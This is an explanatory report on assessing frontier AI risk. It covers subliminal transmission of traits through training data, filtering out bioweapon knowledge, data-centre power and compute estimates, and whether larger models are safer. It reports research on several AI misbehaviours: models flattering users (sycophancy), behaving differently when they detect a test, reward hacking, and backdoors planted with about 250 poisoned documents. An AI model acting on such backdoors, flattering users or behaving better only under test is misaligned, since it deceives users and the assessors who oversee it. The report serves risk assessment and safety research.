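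Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, found the same effect in ordinary prose. They told a teacher model to love a certain animal and had it paraphrase unrelated text. Training on the paraphrases raised a student model's preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points, even when the text expressed dislike of it. Reading the data for suspicious content would not have caught this. Other experiments have transmitted misaligned behaviour, which is far more serious.

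Researchers dispute how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on instead of all the parameters. Until they settle this, a company that trains a model on an older model's output should record which model wrote which data. If it later finds that the older model deceives its users, it should test the newer one for the same behaviour, even if the training data looked harmless.

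### Filtering as a safeguard

Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens after removing documents likely to contain knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Their stricter filter removed every document with at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the pre-training documents. A second version used a small classifier in the last stage of training to keep harmless documents that the blocklist had flagged. Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute.

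The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics and did just as well on unrelated tests. They also resisted fine-tuning meant to restore that knowledge, for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times as much as safeguards added after training could withstand. This resistance is especially valuable for open-weight models, because their developers can't stop users from modifying them. The tests used multiple-choice questions and similar measures of knowledge, so they don't show directly how much harder filtering would make it to build a weapon.

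Results for larger models are promising. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites two studies of language models with up to 5 billion parameters, in which filtering weakened the unwanted skill more in larger models.

A model can still use information filtered from its training data if someone supplies it later. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it about as well as unfiltered ones did. None of the defences they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with such passages. They point out that an attacker who can find the passage could also read it without a model, though a capable model might explain it or combine it with other sources. Filtering can also fail if a model infers what was removed. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that testers often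 got ESM3, a protein model, to reconstruct known hazardous proteins from fragments, even though its developers had removed such sequences from its training data.

How much a filter protects the public depends on other developers, since an attacker can switch to a rival's unfiltered open-weight model. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and Hanke, 2026) therefore proposes controlling the data itself. It sorts pathogen data into five levels by how much the data could add to a model's dangerous capabilities, and proposes new rules for newly created data. This would do little about data people have already copied, but it could keep new laboratory results out of everyone's training sets.

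A shortage of text could lead companies to filter less, because discarding 8% of the documents matters more when replacements are hard to find. A company that relies on a filter should test its model while it has access to search tools and after hostile fine-tuning. It should repeat the assessment if it loosens the filter or a comparable unfiltered model appears.

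## Will electricity limit AI, and what does energy use reveal?

Developers who run short of text can reuse it or generate more, but they can't run chips without electricity, so a power shortage could delay more capable models. A site that draws as much power as a city is also hard to hide, and outsiders can estimate from its power use how large a training run its user could attempt. Generating the electricity can pollute the air and warm the climate, and the Code of Practice lists the environment among the things to consider when looking for further systemic risks. On present evidence, power shortages will delay some sites but probably won't hold back the largest training runs of the next two years.

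### How much electricity do data centres use?

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that all data centres together used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025. That was about 1.5% of the world's electricity, and AI-focused sites used about a third of the data-centre total, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026). The AI-focused share is growing, since consumption at those sites rose by 50% in 2025, compared with 17% for all data centres, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

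The IEA's latest *World Energy Outlook*, from November 2026, projects that data centres will use about 1,000 TWh of electricity in 2030, with AI sites accounting for roughly three quarters of the increase (summarised in Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*). Current use is also uncertain, since S&P Global's estimate for 2025 is about 60% higher than the IEA's, partly because it includes cryptocurrency mining.

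Forecasters also need to distinguish capacity from consumption. TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı* reports the IEA's figure of 120 gigawatts (GW) for the capacity of all existing data centres. But 485 TWh a year is an average of only 55 GW, so a forecaster who assumed that data centres always run at full capacity would overestimate their consumption more than twofold.

### From a gigawatt to a training run

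An assessor who knows a site's power can estimate the largest training run it could support. The following example uses a 1 GW site filled with Nvidia's H100 chips. Most of the inputs come from *Methodology*, Epoch AI's explanation of how it estimates the size of data centres.

1. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. The rest of the server and the network raise this by a factor of about 1.74, and cooling and other building systems by a further 1.2, which gives about 1,460 watts per chip.
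2. One billion watts divided by 1,460 is about 684,000 chips.
3. Each chip can do 1.979 × 10^15 operations a second at 8-bit precision, so together they can do 1.35 × 10^21.
4. At 40% utilisation, they actually do 5.4 × 10^20.
5. Ninety days is 7.8 million seconds, so the run totals about 4.2 × 10^27 FLOP.

That is about eight times the compute used to train Grok 4. At 16-bit precision, the result would be half as large. Grok 4's energy use provides a rough check. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 310 gigawatt-hours (GWh), while a 1 GW site uses 2,160 GWh in 90 days. At Grok 4's ratio of compute to energy, the site would perform 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP, close to the result above.

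More efficient chips raise the limit considerably. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by the American power-industry research institute EPRI and Epoch AI, finds that AI chips have become 26% to 40% more energy-efficient each year. Nvidia's B200 draws 1,000 watts but is 2.27 times as fast as the H100, so it does about 60% more work per watt. The table continues these trends from the B200, with the other assumptions unchanged. The last column uses the 2 × 10^29 FLOP training run that Epoch AI considered feasible by 2030.

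| Chip | FLOP from 1 GW in 90 days | Power for 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 4.2 × 10^27 | 48 GW |
| B200 (late 2024) | 6.7 × 10^27 | 30 GW |
| Late 2030, if efficiency improves 26% a year | 2.7 × 10^28 | 7.5 GW |
| Late 2030, if efficiency improves 40% a year | 5.0 × 10^28 | 4.0 GW |

Training for 300 days instead of 90 would reduce the power needed by another factor of 3.3, so a run using the most efficient chips in the table would need 1.2 GW. Assuming H100s and a 90-day run would overestimate the power needed by a factor of 40.

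### How much power will one run need?

OpenAI trained GPT-4 on a cluster that drew about 22 megawatts (MW). The site where xAI trained Grok 3 and Grok 4 had a peak capacity of around 150 MW. EPRI explains the trend with a formula that divides the growth in training compute by the growth in run length and in chip efficiency. If compute grows 4× a year, runs get 26% longer and chips become 40% more efficient, power grows by 4 / (1.26 × 1.4), or about 2.3× a year.

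EPRI and Epoch AI forecast that the largest training runs will each need 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and more than 4 GW by 2030. They expect this power demand to grow somewhat faster than before because companies can't lengthen their training runs much further. Epoch AI gives a range of 4 to 16 GW for 2030.

The forecast depends mostly on its assumption that training compute will keep growing 4.2× a year, but the record for training compute may have grown only about twofold a year since Grok 3. At twofold growth, with efficiency improving 33% a year and runs getting 10% longer each year, power demand would grow by less than 1.4× a year. Demand of 150 MW in 2025 would then reach only about 0.7 GW in 2030. EPRI also warns that these factors affect one another. For example, a company with more efficient chips may train a larger model instead of saving power.

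Some existing sites are already larger than 0.7 GW. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the largest in November by IT power, which covers the computing equipment but not the cooling:

- New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, has about 1,037 MW.
- SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 has about 946 MW.
- OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has about 824 MW.

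About 80% of Epoch AI's estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top two could easily be wrong. New Carlisle leads in power, but Colossus 2 leads in computing capacity, presumably because its chips perform more computation per watt. According to Epoch AI, the record for a site's power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. These rates imply that computing capacity per watt at the largest sites grows about 1.4× a year.

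The largest planned site, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028. This and several other planned sites could supply the 1 to 2 GW that EPRI expects a training run to need that year. No site on Epoch AI's list could supply 4 GW, but the list includes few projects due more than two or three years ahead. A company could also train one model across several sites. EPRI reports that developers have synchronised data centres 15 to 50 miles apart.

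### Is power the binding constraint?

The strongest evidence that electricity could limit AI comes from local grids. Data centres use more than a quarter of the electricity in Virginia and over 20% in Ireland. In northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland, companies have planned far more data centre capacity than the grids can currently support, though the IEA expects that "not all this prospective capacity will be built". Worldwide, more than 2,500 GW of power plants, storage projects and large electricity users are waiting for a grid connection, according to Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026).

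Some American developers want to avoid the wait by generating electricity on site, usually from natural gas. Reliable supply requires 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre uses, and gas turbines are scarce after orders rose 70% in 2025. When the IEA checked these projects by satellite, only about a fifth had started clearing land or building. It expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas power worldwide by 2030. By August 2026, developers were planning about 180 GW of new gas plants linked to American data centres, though this total may include plants that would supply the grid.

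Ostrovsky (2026) argues in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide for Epoch AI, that the United States will probably keep up with demand because companies that can afford the chips can also afford the power. Power is indeed a small part of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre typically costs about $30 billion per gigawatt, or $6 billion a year when spread over five years. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity to run one gigawatt at full power costs about $0.7 billion a year. Doubling the price of electricity would therefore raise the total annual cost by only about 10%.

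Ostrovsky also points out that xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140 MW data centre online in 122 days. The American grid could also free up 76 GW of capacity if data centres cut their annual consumption by 0.25% by partly shutting down when demand peaks. Ostrovsky concedes that data centres would already do this if it were easy.

Both sides may be right over different periods. High prices encourage manufacturers to build more turbines and transformers, but a company that needs one next month may not be able to buy one at any price. Power is also only one of several bottlenecks. The IEA expects a shortage of the fast memory used in AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027.

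An electricity shortage would probably affect running models for users more than the largest training runs, because serving hundreds of millions of users takes many sites, while a training run may need only one.

A developer still shouldn't count on a power shortage to hold competitors back. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year and chips become a third more energy-efficient, a company limited to 1 GW can still quadruple its effective compute each year, provided it can afford to keep replacing its chips. An attacker who runs a downloaded model on one server hardly depends on new power stations.

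### What outsiders can see

AI data centres are fairly easy to recognise from above. Epoch AI looks for outdoor cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, then estimates a site's power from the number and size of the cooling fans. At a Google building in Omaha, it found seven cooling towers with two large fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. But errors can be large. At Fairwater, Epoch AI initially misidentified the type of cooling and calculated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

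Permits can reveal a company's plans before construction starts. In the United States, data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may include the generators' capacity, the owner's name and the number of planned buildings. Grid operators also sometimes announce large new connections. But plans can change, as when Microsoft paused the second phase of Fairwater in January 2025.

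Coverage is also incomplete. Epoch AI estimates that its database contains 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Some Amazon buildings that can hold tens of thousands of chips have no obvious external cooling.

Neither images nor permits show whether a site trains models or serves users. The same chips can often do both, and a company can switch between the two overnight. Cloud companies also rent capacity to AI developers under contracts that are often secret, so outsiders may not know whose models a site runs.

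Meter readings would give only limited evidence of what a data center is doing. In principle, a long training run should draw power day and night, while the power used to serve users should rise and fall with demand. But a company can fill quiet hours with experiments, and the IEA says both training and serving can cause large, rapid swings in power. Power is also a poor measure of how much work a server does. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) increased the traffic to a small AI server from 1 to 16 requests a second. The server produced almost four times as many tokens, but its power use rose by only 16%.

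An assessor should therefore treat a site's power as an upper limit on the training run it could support. If Fairwater reaches 2,263 MW and uses chips as efficient as the B200, it could perform about 1.8 × 10^28 FLOP in 90 days, or 36 times Grok 4's training compute. More efficient chips would raise that limit, and serving users would leave less power for training. A developer can use the limit to plan for a competitor's largest possible run, but it has no similar warning of models trained with little power. DeepSeek-V3's training needed only about 3 MW, while Epoch AI mostly tracks sites planned for at least 100 MW.

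### How much energy does a query use?

Estimates of the energy used by an ordinary chatbot message are low and fairly consistent. Google has published one for its Gemini chatbot, and *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues) models the energy use of large models under realistic conditions. Agents use far more energy. Climate scientist Zeke Hausfather logged eight weeks of his own work with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and estimated the energy used from the number of tokens (*The real energy use of agentic AI*, The Climate Brink). Luo and colleagues measured the electricity a whole server used while an agent repaired software.

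| Task | Energy in watt-hours (Wh) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt | 0.24 | Google, 2025 |
| Median query to a large model | 0.31 (middle half 0.16 to 0.60) | Oviedo and colleagues, modelled |
| Agent request with reasoning | about 50 | IEA estimate, AI chips only |
| Claude Code prompt from a heavy user | about 150 (60 to 290) | The Climate Brink, tokens logged, energy estimated |
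| Software repair by an agent | 830 | Luo and colleagues, measured |

Hausfather's agent called the model about 12 times for each prompt, and 96% of the tokens were earlier material that the model reread. Each reread token takes much less energy than a new one, but nobody outside the companies knows exactly how much less. This uncertainty is the main reason for the wide range in the table.

The 830 Wh figure probably overstates what a commercial service would use, because the server worked on one task at a time. A busy server processes many requests together, so each token takes much less energy. At the rate Luo and colleagues measured on a busy server, the same number of output tokens would take about 13 Wh. That is probably too low for an agent, which also rereads long texts and waits for its tools. The figure for a commercial service could be almost anywhere between the two.

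Energy use also depends heavily on the choice of model. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) reports the energy that AI chips used to run 86 models. Among models that scored above 80% on a mathematics competition, a correct answer took between 1.5 and 50 Wh, depending on the model and the hardware. Turning on reasoning raised energy use by about 3.7 times on average. Token counts did not reliably predict energy use, because in 18% to 24% of model pairs, the model that generated more tokens used less energy. These measurements exclude the energy used by the rest of the server and the building. Luo and colleagues found that measuring only the AI chips missed 41% to 45% of a server's energy use.

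### Why efficiency need not reduce total use

The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Yet electricity use at AI-focused sites grew by half in 2025. If both figures held for all AI work, the amount of work would have grown about fifteenfold. This resembles the Jevons paradox, in which a resource becomes cheaper and people use so much more of it that total consumption rises.

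People are also giving AI larger tasks. If one query in ten needs long reasoning and uses 15 times as much energy as the others, total energy use is 2.4 times what it would be with short queries alone. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that better models, software and hardware could together reduce energy use by 8 to 20 times, which would more than offset that increase. It would not offset a general move from chatbot messages at 0.3 Wh to agent requests at 50 Wh, which use about 170 times as much energy.

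### Environmental harm and the disclosure rule

For now, the clearest environmental damage is local. Ostrovsky cites an analysis that found nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, rose sharply in Memphis neighbourhoods near Colossus 1 after xAI installed gas turbines. Data centres cause less than 1% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, although the IEA expects their emissions to rise 70% by 2030. A single model's share would be much smaller, so it would rarely count as a systemic risk under the AI Act.

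The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption. Developers who don't know it may estimate it from the computing resources they used. They must give this documentation to the AI Office on request but don't have to publish it. Developers of open-weight models under free and open-source licences are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk. The form in the Code's transparency chapter includes a field for the energy used in training.

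That figure could help officials check a developer's compute estimate. By the calculation above, 10^25 FLOP on H100s takes about 5 GWh at 8-bit precision and 10 GWh at 16-bit. If a developer reported 40 GWh for a model it said was below the EU's threshold, officials would have good reason to ask for its chip records.

Training energy is much less useful for judging environmental harm. Training Grok 4 took electricity equal to about 0.2% of what AI-focused data centres consumed in 2025. Most of the rest probably went to running models, and some to experiments. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), a literature review, suggests that energy per successful task may be more meaningful than energy per token, since one request to an agent can trigger many calls to the model. Multiplying energy per successful task by the number of tasks users complete would give a much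 better estimate of a model's total energy use.

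## Are bigger models safer?

More compute, better algorithms and larger data centres will let developers build bigger models. The evidence doesn't show that bigger models are safer, so an assessor can't assume that this growth will reduce risk. Larger models usually answer more questions correctly, but they don't reliably behave better or resist more attacks, and they can do more damage when something goes wrong.

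### What "safer" and "bigger" mean

People who call a model safer may mean any of four things:

- It makes fewer mistakes, such as giving the wrong dose of a drug.
- It behaves better. For example, it doesn't flatter its users or go beyond its permissions.
- It is harder to misuse, because attackers struggle to get past its refusals or tamper with its training.
- It would do less harm if it failed in one of these ways.

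A change in a model can improve one aspect of safety and worsen another. For example, a model that gets better at chemistry will give students fewer wrong answers, but it will also be more useful to people who want to poison someone.

"Bigger" is ambiguous too. It can refer to parameters, training compute or general capability, and studies often use one as a stand-in for another, although they can differ widely. In a table of models in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024), the largest Llama 2 has 40% as many parameters as the largest GPT-3 but about 2.6 times as much training compute.

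The clearest evidence about size comes from families of models that one developer trained in the same way at several sizes. These families are mostly open-weight and fairly small. The table by Zhou and colleagues leaves GPT-4's parameters, training tokens and compute blank because OpenAI never published them, and the developers of today's leading closed models are just as secretive. When one of them releases a model that behaves better than its predecessor, outsiders can't tell whether size contributed. The company has usually also changed the training data, post-training and safeguards. The new model may even have used less training compute, as GPT-5 probably did compared with GPT-4.5.

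### Do bigger models make fewer mistakes?

Zhou and colleagues tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and practical tasks such as reformatting data. They sorted the answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant, which meant a refusal, an evasion or text that didn't answer the question.

The share of correct answers rose with training compute, as scaling laws would suggest. But the share of incorrect answers did not fall, and among models without post-training it rose considerably. Larger models avoided questions less often, and many of the answers they gave instead were wrong.

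Suppose a small model gets 40 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and avoids the other 40. A larger model gets 65 right and 33 wrong, and avoids two. The larger model is much more accurate, but someone who acts on every answer without checking will make 33 mistakes instead of 20.

Checking the models' answers offers limited protection, because people in Zhou and colleagues' study often accepted wrong ones. Users couldn't avoid errors by asking only easy questions either, because even the most capable models failed some very easy ones. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. No LLaMA model got 60% of the easiest questions right in any subject, after adjusting the science scores for lucky guesses.

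These results partly reflect what developers chose to reward. The researchers compared nine of the LLaMA and BLOOM models with and without post-training. The post-trained versions avoided far fewer questions and gave more wrong answers, probably because developers had penalised answers that sounded unsure. Developers could instead reward a model for admitting that it doesn't know. The models date from 2020 to 2023, and none used tools or reasoned at length before answering, so the exact pattern may not hold for current models.

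Small changes to a question can also cause a model to make mistakes. *FLUKE* (2025) measures this for three sizes of Llama 3.1 on school mathematics problems, using a score where higher is worse. Averaged over 11 kinds of change, such as misspellings and passive sentences, the score fell from 10.4 for the model with 8 billion parameters to 3.8 for the one with 70 billion. At 405 billion parameters it was 5.4, so the largest model did no better than the middle one. Negation remained hard at every size, with scores of 22, 17 and 18.

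### Will the remaining errors be accidents?

An assessor also wants to know what kind of mistakes a larger model will make. If it makes the same mistake every time, it may have learned the wrong goal. If its mistakes vary from one attempt to the next, they look more like accidents. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated the two by giving models the same task at least 30 times and using a standard formula:

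error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error that remains after averaging a model's answers, and variance is the error that comes from differences between attempts. A model that always picks the same wrong answer has only bias. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error due to variance "error-incoherence".

In a comparison of models of different sizes in Alibaba's Qwen3 family, up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made fewer errors on exam questions at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, the larger models' remaining errors were more consistent. On the hardest questions, they tended to be less consistent, though this trend was noisy. Reasoning length affected consistency more clearly than model size did. In Qwen3 and three leading closed models from 2025, errors became less consistent the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4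 gave a different response almost every time it was asked how it would respond to being disconnected.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that very capable AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal. The evidence only partly supports this conclusion, which would ease worries about AI scheming.

Incoherence is the share of error due to variance, so it can rise even when error from variance and error from bias both fall. For example, suppose a larger model cuts total error from 0.50 to 0.20 while incoherence rises from 40% to 60%. Error from variance still falls, from 0.20 to 0.12, and error from bias falls from 0.30 to 0.08.

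The experiments also used tasks with clear targets, such as exam questions and software tests. Hägele and colleagues accept that when developers reward the wrong thing, consistent errors could dominate as models improve, which is the concern with reward hacking. Some of the experiments measured how much the content of open-ended answers varied. On that measure, a model that used a different trick each time to reach the same bad outcome would also have looked inconsistent.

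The finding is most useful for planning tests. If failures vary from run to run, one good run proves little, so an assessor should repeat long tasks many times. Averaging the results of several attempts reduces variance, but it can't undo harm an agent has already done, such as deleting a database.

### Do bigger models behave better?

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how closely popular safety tests track general capability. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks, such as MMLU, into a single measure of capability. They checked whether models that ranked higher on this measure also ranked higher on each safety test. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means they are exactly reversed. They repeated the comparison with training compute for the 21 models whose compute they could estimate.

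| Safety test (higher score = safer) | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising what is ethical (ETHICS) | 82% | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81% | 83% |
| Acting ethically in text adventures (MACHIAVELLI) | −50% | −32% |
| Not repeating the user's opinion (sycophancy) | −67% | −67% |
| Resisting jailbreaks (three tests) | −28% to −43% | −9% to −23% |
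| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks (WMDP, three tests) | −81% to −88% | −83% to −91% |

The more capable models in this group were better at recognising ethical behaviour but didn't behave more ethically in the games. They were also more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. Bigger models have more of the knowledge needed to say that lying is wrong, but whether they lie depends on their propensities, which developers have to train and test separately.

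About half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues examined mostly tracked capability or compute. TruthfulQA's correlation with capability is 81%, higher than the average of 67.5% between pairs of ordinary capability benchmarks. A company could therefore train a larger model and present its higher TruthfulQA score as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". An assessor can guard against this by asking how much the increase in capability alone would have raised the score.

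TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions that invite common falsehoods, also shows that such a trend can reverse. When researchers introduced it in 2021, larger models did worse, apparently because they had learned more of the false things that people write. By 2024, more capable models did better, even among those without chat training. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a competition whose results appeared in 2023, collected other tasks on which larger models did worse. Those trends may not all continue.

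Sycophancy continued to increase with model size. Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer, and in 2024 Ren and colleagues found the same pattern in models with and without chat training.

The MASK benchmark (2025) separates honesty from accuracy by checking whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when pressured to lie. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

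The correlations in the table come from models available by 2024, which different companies made with different kinds of post-training. These correlations don't show that size causes flattery, and a company could break the pattern by training specifically against flattery. But they give an assessor no reason to expect that size alone will improve behaviour.

### Are bigger models harder to misuse?

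In 2022 Ganguli and colleagues reported that larger models were generally harder to red-team, meaning that people hired to provoke harmful answers had less success with them. But according to *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), the correlation was weak and the study covered only three model sizes.

Howe and colleagues tested many more sizes, using ten Pythia models with about 8 million to 12 billion parameters and models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family with 0.5 to 14 billion. They fine-tuned the models to sort text, for example into spam and legitimate email, and then ran automated attacks that added text to the input to make a model change a correct answer.

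Whether larger models were harder to fool depended on the task. On film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On a task comparing word lengths, size made no difference.

The pattern was clearer for models with safety training. When the researchers tried to get Qwen2.5 chat models to answer harmful requests they had previously refused, resistance improved with each increase in model size. Howe and colleagues think this is because larger models learn more from each safety training example. In their experiments with adversarial training, which trains a model on examples of attacks, larger models needed fewer examples but more compute to reach the same robustness.

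Attackers can also use more compute. At every model size that Howe and colleagues studied, an attacker could keep the same success rate while increasing compute more slowly than the defender did. If, for instance, the attacker only had to double its compute whenever the defender quadrupled theirs, the defender would lose ground if both increased compute at the same rate. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, so defenders of much larger models might eventually gain the advantage. But that extrapolates from models with at most 14 billion parameters, so it is unreliable for models many times larger.

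Similar results come from reward models, which score other models' answers during training. If a reward model is easy to fool, the model it trains may learn to fool it. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares three strong reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust, and one type of attack worked better the larger the model was.

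An attacker may also poison the training data by planting documents on the web in the hope that a developer will train on them. The documents can create a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears in the prompt. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text.

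Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attacker must poison a fixed share of a model's training data. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using a fairly harmless backdoor that made the model write gibberish. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, these documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. To poison 0.1% of the tokens, an attacker would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

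If this held for frontier models, growth in training data would help the attacker, because a developer that collects more of the web is more likely to include the planted documents and has more text to check. But a backdoor that disables a frontier model's safeguards might be much harder to plant than one that produces gibberish. It would also have to survive the later stages of training. A different backdoor planted by Souly and colleagues gradually weakened when they continued training on clean text. In fine-tuning, they again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data.

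### Can a bigger model tell that it is being tested?

Behavioural tests are less reliable if a model can recognise when it is being tested and behave better as a result. If this ability grows with model size, larger models could look safer than they are.

Researchers check whether a model distinguishes test questions from ordinary requests by using a probe, a calculation that tries to tell the two apart from the model's internal numbers. They score the probe by AUROC, the probability that it rates a random test question as more test-like than a random ordinary request. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

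*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the signal of evaluation awareness rises with model size along a power law, based on 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. The paper suggests using this curve to forecast deceptive behaviour in larger models. But it leaves out Alibaba's Qwen models, whose results did not fit the trend, on the grounds that they might have seen test data in training.

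*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) put Qwen back in and tested more sizes from the same families. Manek also looked for signs that the models had memorised the test and found none. The last column of the table shows how often a model was right when Manek asked it whether a prompt was a test.

| Family | Billions of parameters | Probe score (AUROC) | Correct when asked |
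|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 | 0.71, 0.79, 0.79, 0.69, 0.75, 0.73 | 56%, 49%, 48%, 59%, 62%, 59% |
| Gemma 2 | 2, 9, 27 | 0.76, 0.66, 0.59 | 77%, 61%, 51% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1, 3 | 0.87, 0.69 | 51%, 52% |

In Qwen, the signal goes up and down as the models get larger, and in Gemma it falls. The strongest signal comes from one of the smallest models, which did no better than chance when asked. These results are hard to reconcile with a universal power law. The earlier study included only two sizes of Llama and one of OpenAI's open-weight models, so its single curve for all the model families could hide differences within each family.

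Neither study shows that the signal changed how the models behaved. A probe can find information that a model never uses. The signal is common, though. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports probe scores above 0.7 for all six open-weight models it covers, which have 7 to 49 billion parameters.

An assessor therefore has to measure test awareness for each model rather than infer it from size. One way is to compare how the model behaves on obvious tests and on close copies of real use. If a model breaks the rules in 1% of obvious tests but 4% of realistic ones, the company should use the 4% in its risk estimate, and even that may be too low.

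### Can better behaviour make up for greater capability?

Larger models generally have more dangerous knowledge of the kind useful for weapons and cyberattacks. Ren and colleagues compared models and found that this knowledge correlated strongly with capability, so the more capable models scored as less safe on tests of it. They conclude that a more capable model can be more truthful and still pose a greater overall risk.

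Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Suppose a company replaces an AI agent with a more capable one that takes harmful actions a quarter as often. Because the new agent is more capable, the company lets it manage whole networks instead of single computers, so each harmful action does ten times as much damage.

| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks per year | 1 million | 1 million |
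| Harmful actions | 1 in 10,000 tasks | 1 in 40,000 tasks |
| Incidents per year | 100 | 25 |
| Average damage per incident | €1,000 | €10,000 |
| Expected damage per year | €100,000 | €250,000 |

The new agent takes harmful actions a quarter as often per task as the old one but causes 2.5 times as much expected damage. To cause only as much expected damage as the old agent, it would have to take harmful actions a tenth as often. If its success also led customers to give it three times as many tasks, it would have to take harmful actions a thirtieth as often per task.

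If the company instead gave the new agent only the old agent's permissions, and each incident again cost €1,000, the expected damage would be €25,000, a quarter of what it was before. A more capable and better-behaved model may therefore be safer in the same job, and the risk rises because people give it a bigger job. Developers could limit this risk by expanding a model's permissions more slowly than its abilities.

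Restricting permissions works less well against the four risks that the Code of Practice names. A model that is good at hacking may get permissions that nobody gave it. Good behaviour helps against deliberate misuse only as long as the model keeps refusing. Anyone who steals the model or downloads its parameters can fine-tune it to stop refusing, and its capability will then matter far more than its original behaviour.

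Some harms are also beyond weaker models. A model that can't help design a pathogen doesn't pose that risk even if it never refuses, whereas a more capable model that refuses 999 out of 1,000 requests for such help does. Better behaviour may make the risk small enough to accept, but only perfect behaviour would eliminate it.

It is also hard to prove that behaviour has improved enough. In 1,000 test tasks, the old agent would have a 90% chance of taking no harmful action and the new one a 98% chance, so the company would most likely see no harmful actions from either. To show with 95% confidence that the new agent takes harmful actions in fewer than 1 in 40,000 tasks, the company would need about 120,000 tasks with none. It could measure the greater capability quite well with a much smaller test. A company that relies on better behaviour to offset greater capability is therefore relying on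 an improvement it can barely measure.

Expected damage also doesn't show how the harm is distributed. The new agent's 25 incidents could cost €10,000 each, or 24 could cost €1,000 each and one €226,000. Both total €250,000, but a company could absorb the smaller losses as a running cost, while the single large one might bankrupt a customer. If the harm were on the scale of a pandemic, no later gains could make up for it, so an average is a poor basis for deciding whether to accept the risk.

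### When the Code treats a model as "similarly safe or safer"

The Code of Practice largely avoids this trade-off. It reduces a signatory's duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, but a clearly more capable model can't qualify, however well it behaves. The rule applies to each systemic risk separately, so a model can qualify for manipulation but not for cyber offence.

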